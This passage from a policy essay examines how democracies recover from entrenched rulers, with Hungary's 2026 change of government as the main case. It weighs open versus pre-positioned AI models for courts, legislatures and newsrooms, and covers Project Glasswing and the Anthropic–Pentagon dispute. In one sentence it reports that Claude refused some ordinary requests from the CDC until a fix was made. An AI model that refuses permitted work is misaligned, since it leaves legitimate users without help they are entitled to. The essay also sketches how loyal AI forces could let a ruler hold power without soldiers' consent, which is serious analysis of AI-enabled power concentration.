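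Bianchi and colleagues blame loyalists the old ruler left in key posts, new leaders who come to like the powers they inherit, and less favourable international conditions. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena beat President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 by promising to limit the presidency. Rajapaksa's appointees obstructed the reforms, and in 2018 Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with Rajapaksa. Zambia's opposition won in 2021, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes the country as an autocracy again.

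Both sets of findings can be true, because rulers often fall but the institutions they damaged stay weak, and the next leader can exploit them. Open models that catch up late are therefore somewhat more useful than they would be if there were only one takeover to resist. A court that got a model too late for one takeover may still have it when the next one starts a few years later.

### How Orbán rebuilt the Hungarian state

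Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in April 2010 and more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution on its own. A year later it passed a new constitution with only its own coalition's votes. Changing the law on many important subjects now required a two-thirds majority, so a later government with an ordinary majority would have to keep Orbán's rules.

When Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax in 2010, parliament took away most of its power over budget and tax laws. Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and let the governing party choose them on its own. It also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200. András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, criticised these changes, and parliament ended his term early.

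A new media regulator consisted entirely of Fidesz nominees with nine-year terms. Hungary's largest opposition newspaper, *Népszabadság*, closed suddenly in October 2016. In November 2018, pro-government owners gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review.

Fidesz also halved the size of parliament, redrew the districts and added a bonus for the parties of winning candidates. Votes for losing district candidates already helped their parties win extra seats from a national list, and the new rules count the winner's surplus too. If a candidate wins by 25,000 votes to 15,000, the loser's party adds 15,000 votes to its national total and the winner's party adds 9,999. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the vote.

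### The election of April 2026

The same electoral system later worked against Orbán, because although the redrawn districts favoured Fidesz, the bonus went to whichever party came first. On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 54% of the vote and 70% of the seats, while Fidesz got 38% and 26%. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that this is almost a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote.

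*The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (Végh, 2026) concludes that electoral autocracies can be more vulnerable than they look if the opposition is coordinated and ready when the ruler loses support. Orbán had captured institutions meant to be impartial, but he still needed to win votes. His opponents could stand and campaign, people could vote in secret, and the result stood. This was not guaranteed, since the *Democracy Report* had listed Hungary a month earlier among countries whose election authorities were losing autonomy. Orbán also never censored the internet or took full control of every town hall, and the European Union, which he could not control, withheld billions of euros from his government. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May, and his ministers took office three days later.

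New technology probably helped, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Magyar became famous in February 2024 through an interview on Partizán, an independent YouTube channel, which got more than two million views in a country of under ten million people. This fits the finding that mobile internet hurts governments that control the traditional media but leave the internet open. However, Fidesz used the same platforms with more money, and its politicians shared AI-generated videos attacking Magyar. YouTube and Facebook were also popular in 2018 and 2022, when Fidesz won easily. A weak economy and a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case explain the change between 2022 and 2026 better than any new tool. In *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, Scheppele (2026) credits Magyar's disciplined campaign. In an ECPS interview, *Dr. Folsz*, the political scientist Hanna Folsz discusses her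 article on how civil society defeated Orbán.

Research on other countries also suggests that no single group is enough. *Unity makes strength* (Panzano and Tomini, 2026) compared 69 episodes of democratic decline that began in democracies between 2000 and 2023. Democracy survived most reliably when several groups resisted together, such as judges or officials, opposition parties and peaceful protesters. If that is right, an AI model that helped only one of these groups would make less difference than one that all of them could use.

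### What the new government has undone

With two-thirds of the seats, Tisza could change the rules as easily as Fidesz had. In July it removed President Tamás Sulyok and the head of the Constitutional Court, Péter Polt, who had been Orbán's chief prosecutor. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) called this perilous but necessary. Later that month parliament elected Tisza's candidate to the court in a hurried process that critics compared to Orbán's methods (HRT, *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda*, 2026). From the right, *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (McCarthy, 2026) objected that Magyar had no mandate to weaken the barriers that protected Hungary from Brussels.

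Baka, the judge whose term Orbán's majority cut short, is now president. He asked the Constitutional Court to review the new government's law on recovering and protecting state assets, and on 3 December the court struck down several provisions. Gábor's *Alkotmányellenesnek minősítette a vagyonvédelmi törvény több rendelkezését az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) reports that the provisions restricted private investors' property rights too much, while the summary in Pester Lloyd's *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert* (2026) says the judges thought the law favoured private investors. Either way, the bill goes back to parliament. The ruling looks more like a working check than obstruction by Orbán's loyalists, because Tisza's parliament installed the president who brought the case.

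Other repairs have barely begun. According to Verstl's *Orbans Erbe lastet schwer auf Ungarns Rechtsstaat* (2026), a European Commission report in July described how Orbán's changes still burdened the courts and media. A new constitution is at an early stage. Gábor's *Így készül az új alkotmány* (2026) reports that the government has published a bill for a 40-member drafting body that includes the opposition, universities and civil society. The body would have no power to decide, and the government would write the final text. Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) adds that the government inherited an empty treasury and officials who can still block it.

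Magyar faces a dilemma that Bianchi and colleagues describe. If a new government follows the old rules, its predecessor's loyalists can obstruct it for years, but if it breaks or rewrites them, it sets a precedent for the next leader to do the same. Poland has moved more slowly since 2023 because its new government lacked the votes to override presidential vetoes, and its democracy score is still below the 2015 level. Hungary has moved faster because voters happened to give Magyar the same two-thirds majority that Orbán once had. Under a more proportional system, his 54% of the vote might have left him stuck like Poland's government.

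It is too early to say whether Hungary disproves V-Dem's warning about declines that last more than a decade. Orbán's defeat shows that a ruler can lose an election after 16 years of entrenching himself, but the warning was about regaining the old level of democracy, which would take Hungary years even if everything went well.

### Courts, media and armies

Judges have no force of their own, and people may find other news sources if a ruler captures the media. An army can act without a judge's ruling or a newspaper's support, and neither courts nor newspapers can stop it unless some soldiers listen to them.

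| | How a ruler captures it | Whether opponents can build a substitute | How they can win it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Appointments, retirement rules, limits on jurisdiction | Hardly, since foreign courts can't enforce rulings inside the country | New laws and appointments after a change of government |
| Media | Ownership, licences, state advertising | Yes, online or from abroad | New owners and regulators, or staff who stop obeying |
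| Armed forces | Loyal commanders, pay, rival units | Only by raising another force | Refusal from within, or defeat |

People inside captured institutions can change sides quickly once the ruler looks finished. Immediately after Hungary's election, journalists at the state news agency demanded their editorial independence back, according to Јаковљевић's *Мађарску чека највећа медијска реформа у савременој историји* (2026). Their demand was useful but came after the result was known, whereas soldiers who change sides can decide the outcome.

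Venezuela's opposition won the election of July 2024 but could not take power. Its volunteers collected printed tally sheets from polling stations across the country and published more than 80% of them online within days. The sheets showed that Edmundo González had beaten President Nicolás Maduro by about two to one. This use of technology to expose electoral fraud convinced many foreign governments, but the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner, the supreme court agreed, and the generals stayed loyal to him. Maduro began another term in January 2025 and held power until US forces captured him a year later. In Hungary the opposition also won the vote, but Orbán left office, so the army never had to choose a side.

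*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, provides the broadest evidence. It compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments, and finds that about half of the nonviolent ones succeeded and a quarter of the violent ones did. Nonviolent campaigns did much better when soldiers or police defected. Large, varied crowds made defection more likely, partly because they included the soldiers' relatives and neighbours. When Serbians stormed their parliament in October 2000 to make Slobodan Milošević accept his election defeat, many police officers ignored orders to use force.

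Part of this link may exist because soldiers desert rulers who are already losing. As in Singh's theory of coups, they try to guess who will win. Even so, a ruler who is losing support can often hold on for years if enough armed people keep obeying. In Syria tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after 2011, but the core units, whose officers came largely from President Bashar al-Assad's own Alawite minority, kept fighting. Assad fell in December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels began an offensive that most of his army no longer resisted.

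Sharon Nepstad's 2013 comparison of Egypt, Bahrain and Syria found that soldiers' choices depended on what they gained from the regime and whether they expected it to survive. Rulers know this, so they recruit from loyal minorities or from abroad. Bahrain's security forces, which suppressed protests in 2011 with help from Saudi troops, included many foreign Sunnis who had few ties to the mostly Shia crowds.

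Loyal AI forces would take that strategy much further, and they would matter long before they replaced every soldier. Suppose a ruler has 30,000 troops and needs 20,000 to hold the capital. He loses control if more than 10,000 refuse to obey. If he adds machines that can do the work of 10,000 soldiers, he loses control only if more than 20,000 refuse. With machines that can do the work of 20,000, he can hold the capital even if every soldier refuses. He would still need people to repair and supply the machines, but fewer than the soldiers they replaced, and they could work far from any crowd.

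Every reversal in V-Dem's data happened under a ruler who depended on people to use force. The 52% and 73% figures are therefore weak evidence of how often democracy would return if rulers could use force without them. Elections might still remove a ruler who was willing to leave, as Orbán was, but the threat of mass refusal would no longer help persuade an unwilling one.

### How a captured state can block open models

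A government that controls the courts and police can limit the use of open models in several ways, but none of them gives it complete control.

| Measure | What it mainly stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data centres and chips | Running the largest models inside the country | Small models on ordinary computers, and large ones abroad |
| Internet shutdown | New downloads, hosted models and sharing of results | Copies on local machines |
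| Criminal penalties | Open use by courts, universities, companies and newspapers | Private use by people who accept the risk |
| Pressure on hosting sites | Easy access to new models | Existing copies, and hosts in other countries |

*Control of computing power* works best against the strongest models. A server that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly what a dozen American homes use on average, and only a handful of manufacturers make such servers. A government can license them and inspect the few data centres that house them, but it can't license and inspect every laptop without crippling its own economy.

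An internet *shutdown* cuts off every hosted model at once, but it is so disruptive, as Afghanistan's was, that most governments use it only for days or weeks. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

*Criminal law* costs less and can last for decades. Since September 2025, Russia has been able to fine people for searching for material it classes as extremist. In January 2025, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill against Chinese AI that critics said could have sent people to prison for downloading DeepSeek's models. The bill did not pass, but it shows that lawmakers can target downloads as well as companies. Such laws harm institutions most, because a court or a registered newspaper can't run an illegal system in its own building, while a student may quietly ignore the ban. A ban therefore pushes AI from institutional use back to personal use,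 which does less to check power.

A state can also block the sites that host open models. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and it requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their services. Chinese companies still have excellent models, several of them open, so a government can keep control without giving up AI. When Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights stayed available on foreign sites. An entrenched ruler might block those sites too, though a democracy that wanted only to protect personal data had no reason to.

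### What survives, and what it is good for

If a government effectively blocks new downloads, people inside the country can keep using the open models they already have, but they can't get newer ones released elsewhere. Small models that run on laptops can still transcribe and translate, but they are much less able to find a hidden payment among a million bank records or protect a network against a state's hackers, which are the tasks where a captured country most needs help.

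Exiles can use any open or closed model they can afford, including the large ones. The Russian news site Meduza, for example, has worked from Latvia since 2014 and kept publishing after Russia blocked it in 2022. But even excellent work abroad may change little at home. In December 2020, Bellingcat and its partners used leaked phone and travel records to name the Russian agents who had followed Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. No Russian court acted on the findings. Navalny returned home, went to prison and died there in 2024.

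Evidence can keep its value until a court can use it. A Syrian military photographer known as Caesar smuggled out tens of thousands of photographs of dead detainees in 2013. German judges used them in a trial that ended in January 2022 with a life sentence for a former intelligence officer, almost three years before Assad fell. An open model could help sort and cross-check an archive like that at any time, and being a year behind the frontier wouldn't matter much. The same is true for a government like Hungary's, which has to trace 16 years of public contracts.

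Open models have the smallest advantage over closed ones in countries like Orbán's Hungary, where the opposition could subscribe to ChatGPT. The advantage is larger in countries such as Russia, Belarus and Iran, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services and the authorities can watch what people send to local ones. But people in those countries can do less with what they learn from a model, because the courts can't rule against the government, elections don't remove it, and the police obey it.

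## Preparing defenders in advance or relying on later open models

*Prepositioning* means giving courts, legislatures, journalists and other defenders AI capacity before any power grab begins. They could get early access to closed frontier models, or install open models on their own machines and replace them regularly. The alternative is to wait and trust that someone will release a good enough open model later.

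| | Early access to closed models | Open models already installed | Waiting for later open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in a crisis | Immediate, while the account works | Immediate, if trained staff can reach the machines | Often more than a year for an institution starting from nothing |
| Capability | The best the developer will share | About a year behind on hard tasks | Close to what the plotters started with, but late |
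| Cost | Usage fees and staff | $750,000 to $1.7 million a year for a leading model | Nothing now, then the same costs in a hurry |
| Risk of misuse | Lower, because the developer can often monitor use | Higher, because no outsider monitors use | None until the release, then the same as for installed models |
| Who can switch it off | The developer, or a government that puts pressure on it | Whoever controls the building, the electricity or the budget | Developers who stop publishing, or a government that blocks downloads |

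An installed model falls further behind the best closed models until its owner replaces it. Suppose each new open model trails the best closed one by seven months on hard tasks, and a court takes three months to put a model into use and replaces it every six months. The court's model is then 10 months behind on its first day of use and 16 months behind on its last, for an average of 13. If the court replaced its model every three months and took only one month to put it into use, the average would fall to nine and a half months. Either model would be a poor match for a state's best hackers, but the court would already have it when a power grab began.

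### Three arguments for preparing early

Forethought proposes sharing AI capabilities with several independent bodies, some capabilities more widely than others. Skill in political strategy would go to many people, including representatives of all parties, because it is most dangerous when only one group has it. Hacking skill would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Several parties would monitor these people, since someone assigned to fix weaknesses could secretly exploit them. Military research would stay restricted, but more than one government body would oversee it.

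Forethought also wants legislatures to build their own technical capacity. Without it, legislators would have to take an AI company's word for what its models can do. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But a leader can't remove all of them alone, and one who never sees a clear opportunity may never try to seize power.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, is more concerned with hackers and terrorists. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments can't keep a dangerous capability from spreading for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly. She compares AI to an imaginary nuclear technology that needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She would treat the time before a capability spreads widely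 as an *adaptation buffer* for society to prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases somewhat, and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities would let preparation start earlier.

Much of that preparation needn't involve AI. Toner's examples include training critical infrastructure operators and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a related case for reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of diffusion.

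The buffer helps less against a power grab because a group inside an AI company, unlike Toner's hackers, may have the capability from the first day. In that case, defenders gain from the buffer only if they also have the model or at least know what it can do.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants people to build defensive technology first, an approach he calls "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy, somebody can pose as everyone's protector and stay in charge permanently. He also wants defences that don't depend on good people being in power, because the central authority may itself be the danger. Repaired software is one such defence, because once a newspaper has installed a security fix, no provider or president can take it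 back by closing an account.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that there may be too little time. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, building good defences may not be enough. He replied that legal liability could discourage reckless uses. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be designed to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Toner also worries about speed, and is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

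### Project Glasswing as a test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that it had not released publicly. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had similar models. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (2026). In June the company added about 150 partners to the roughly 50 it already had, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

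The partners found weaknesses very quickly. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than 10,000 serious ones in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 weaknesses in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious weaknesses to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

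The numbers looked worse by the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of this work as of 2 November. The record listed 37,966 findings, including more than 1,600 duplicates. It marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in early September.

The record's total of 217 probably misses many repairs, since Mozilla alone reported 271 fixes and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But attackers would also leave a weakness alone if everyone had repaired it in time, so we can't tell from this figure whether the programme was unnecessary or successful.

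Anthropic didn't have enough people to check the findings. By October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible weaknesses, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic then began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

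The security expert Bruce Schneier is also sceptical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that Anthropic withheld details outsiders need to judge its results, and disputes that Mythos finds weaknesses better than other models do.

Early access seems to have worked best for organisations like Mozilla, which own their code and employ engineers who can fix it. Courts and legislatures would probably also benefit most if they had both. A parliament with no security staff would get a long list of problems from a model like Mythos and have nobody to fix them.

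Even well-staffed defenders have little time. If open models trail Mythos by the six to seven months that Epoch AI found for cyber skills, nearly all of that time had passed when VulnCheck counted the 217 fixes.

### What a court, legislature, newsroom or inspector general could do

None of the launch partners named above is a court, a legislature or a newspaper. Such institutions benefit from safer software, but they would need a different kind of help during a seizure of power.

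A court could use a prepared model to compare a decree with the constitution, earlier rulings and past emergencies, and to check whether the government's evidence supports its claims. Judges would still have to read the sources and write their own reasons. The model would help most in urgent cases, where a government can file thousands of pages the night before a hearing.

A legislature needs to know immediately which of its powers a decree leaves intact and how many votes it needs to use them. A model connected to its rules and records could help lawyers answer these questions and draft a motion, though it couldn't stop soldiers from keeping members out of the chamber. The model could also help staff find payments or appointments that should have gone before a committee but didn't.

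AI would be most useful to a newsroom for transcribing recordings, translating foreign reports and checking when and where a video was filmed. Reporters would still have to confirm important findings with people, because a government may leak forged documents to discredit whoever publishes them.

An *inspector general* investigates misconduct inside a government agency and can often see internal records that courts and reporters can't. With a model already connected to those records, the office could look for unusual purchases of weapons, sudden transfers of loyal officers or changes to who may command a system. It is the only one of the four institutions likely to notice a plot before the plotters act openly. But inspectors general are easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. Where the law allows it, these offices should therefore send their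 findings to the legislature as they investigate.

### The first 48 hours of an unlawful decree

The following example is invented. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, a president suspends the legislature for 90 days, saying that hackers have attacked the voter register. The constitution lets a majority of legislators cancel an emergency, and the highest court can suspend an unlawful decree. Staff in an unprepared country have only personal chatbot accounts, while in a prepared one all four institutions run open models on their own machines and have practised using them.

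| Time | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0: the government publishes the decree and 80 pages of annexes | Lawyers begin reading | Lawyers get a comparison with the constitution within minutes and start checking it |
| Hour 2: police close the parliament building | Lawyers disagree about whether members may meet elsewhere | Lawyers confirm that they may, and finish a motion to cancel the decree |
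| Hour 6: the government orders AI companies to suspend accounts | The chatbots stop working | The installed models keep running |
| Hour 12: a technician leaks the voter register's security logs | Reporters expect the logs to take them several days | Reporters find signs that the "attack" was a routine test, and ask two engineers to confirm it |
| Hour 24: newspapers publish | They report that the logs exist | They report what the logs show, and the inspector general sends legislators proof that officials drafted the decree three weeks earlier |
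| Hour 36: opponents go to court | Judges have only legal arguments and schedule a hearing for the next week | Judges also have the logs and the earlier draft, and suspend the decree |
| Hour 48: army commanders decide whether to enforce the decree | They have an order from the president | They have the same order and a court ruling against it |

The models save a few days of reading, which lets the court rule before the commanders decide, but they don't make the commanders obey. In Singh's terms, a public ruling becomes common knowledge, yet officers who already expect the president to win may ignore it.

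The example favors AI because a technician happens to leak the right logs and the judges are still independent. Without the leak, reporters would have had nothing to search. If soldiers had taken over the court at hour one, they would have taken its server too. South Korea's assembly stopped Yoon without this kind of help because its power to cancel martial law was clear. Prepared models would help more against a decree that looks lawful or rests on false evidence.

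### How the US government and Anthropic broke with each other

In the example, the government cuts off the chatbots with a single order. Something close to this happened in Washington in February 2026.

Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow all lawful uses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two because it thought Claude couldn't do either safely. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

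Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The same day, the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week.

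The courts took much longer. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, four weeks after they began, and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. However, A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the department had designated the company under two separate laws. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

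In September the appeals court upheld that designation two to one. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law describes. Lin's ruling for Anthropic under the other law also remained in effect, so the result after seven months was split.

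These timings are discouraging for defenders who rely on a hosted model. In August 2025 the GSA agreed to supply Claude to Congress and the courts as well as the executive. A legislature that gets its AI this way depends on the executive to keep the agreement going. If a president cancelled it during a self-coup, four weeks would be far too long to wait for a judge.

Users can also lose a function because of the provider's rules. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but a court that had a request refused on the night of a decree might not have time to wait for a fix.

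A closed model can be safe from interference by its developer, though, if the customer controls a running copy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see what the department asked its deployed models, and could not alter them or shut them down. Few courts or newspapers could negotiate such an arrangement, but anyone can download open weights.

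Neither Anthropic's refusal nor pressure on Anthropic would have disabled an open model that was already installed, but a president who controls the machines it runs on could still have it removed. The Defense Department gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude, and it could give the same order about any open model on its systems. A court or legislature therefore has to run the model on computers that it owns and guards itself.

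Open weights also remove a restraint on the executive. Anthropic set its two limits only by contract and had no technical means to enforce them, but they still led to a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons. An army that used an open model might have no supplier to object. Grogan expects governments to prefer open models partly for this reason, and a president planning a power grab would have the same preference.

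### Captured tools, chosen partners and neglected systems

People who take over an institution also take over its AI tools. They could have downloaded an open model anyway, but the records connected to it may be very valuable. Police who seized a newsroom's searchable archive could search it for the names of sources in an afternoon. Anyone who seized a legislature's AI logs would see which staff had asked how to challenge a decree.

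Installed open models make this worse in one way, because the records and the tool for searching them are in the same building. Institutions can reduce the danger by encrypting their files, deleting logs quickly and keeping the most sensitive names out of the system. They can also keep a second copy of the files and model in another city or country, though each extra copy is another that thieves could steal.

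Giving early access only to selected defenders also concentrates power. Through Glasswing, Anthropic decided whose software to protect first, and its partners got a tool that could also attack their rivals. Forethought's plan spreads this power by including several bodies and all political parties, but somebody still has to choose the bodies. A ruling party could include its own auditors and leave out a hostile newspaper. With open models, nobody has to choose who gets access, but attackers get it too, and only institutions with money and staff can run the largest models.

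Unused capacity also decays as engineers leave, passwords expire and models fall behind. A model that trailed by seven months at release would trail by 31 months if nobody replaced it for two years. Hosted models have an advantage because the provider keeps them current and running, while a court with its own model has to do that work itself.

The best way to keep a system ready is to use it for ordinary work. A court that searches its own archive with a model every day will notice when the model breaks, and its staff will know which kinds of answers to distrust. The backup copy also needs testing. Twice a year, staff could disconnect the building from the internet, start the backup and check who is allowed to use it if the chief judge is under arrest.

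Cutting a court's budget may be easier than attacking its server. A president whose party controls the legislature can stop funding the court's engineers a year before openly trying to seize power, and the cut will look like routine saving. At the earlier estimate of $1.7 million a year for an installation with a backup, an independent reserve of about $5 million would keep the system running for three years. The reserve would help only if the court could spend it without the executive's approval.
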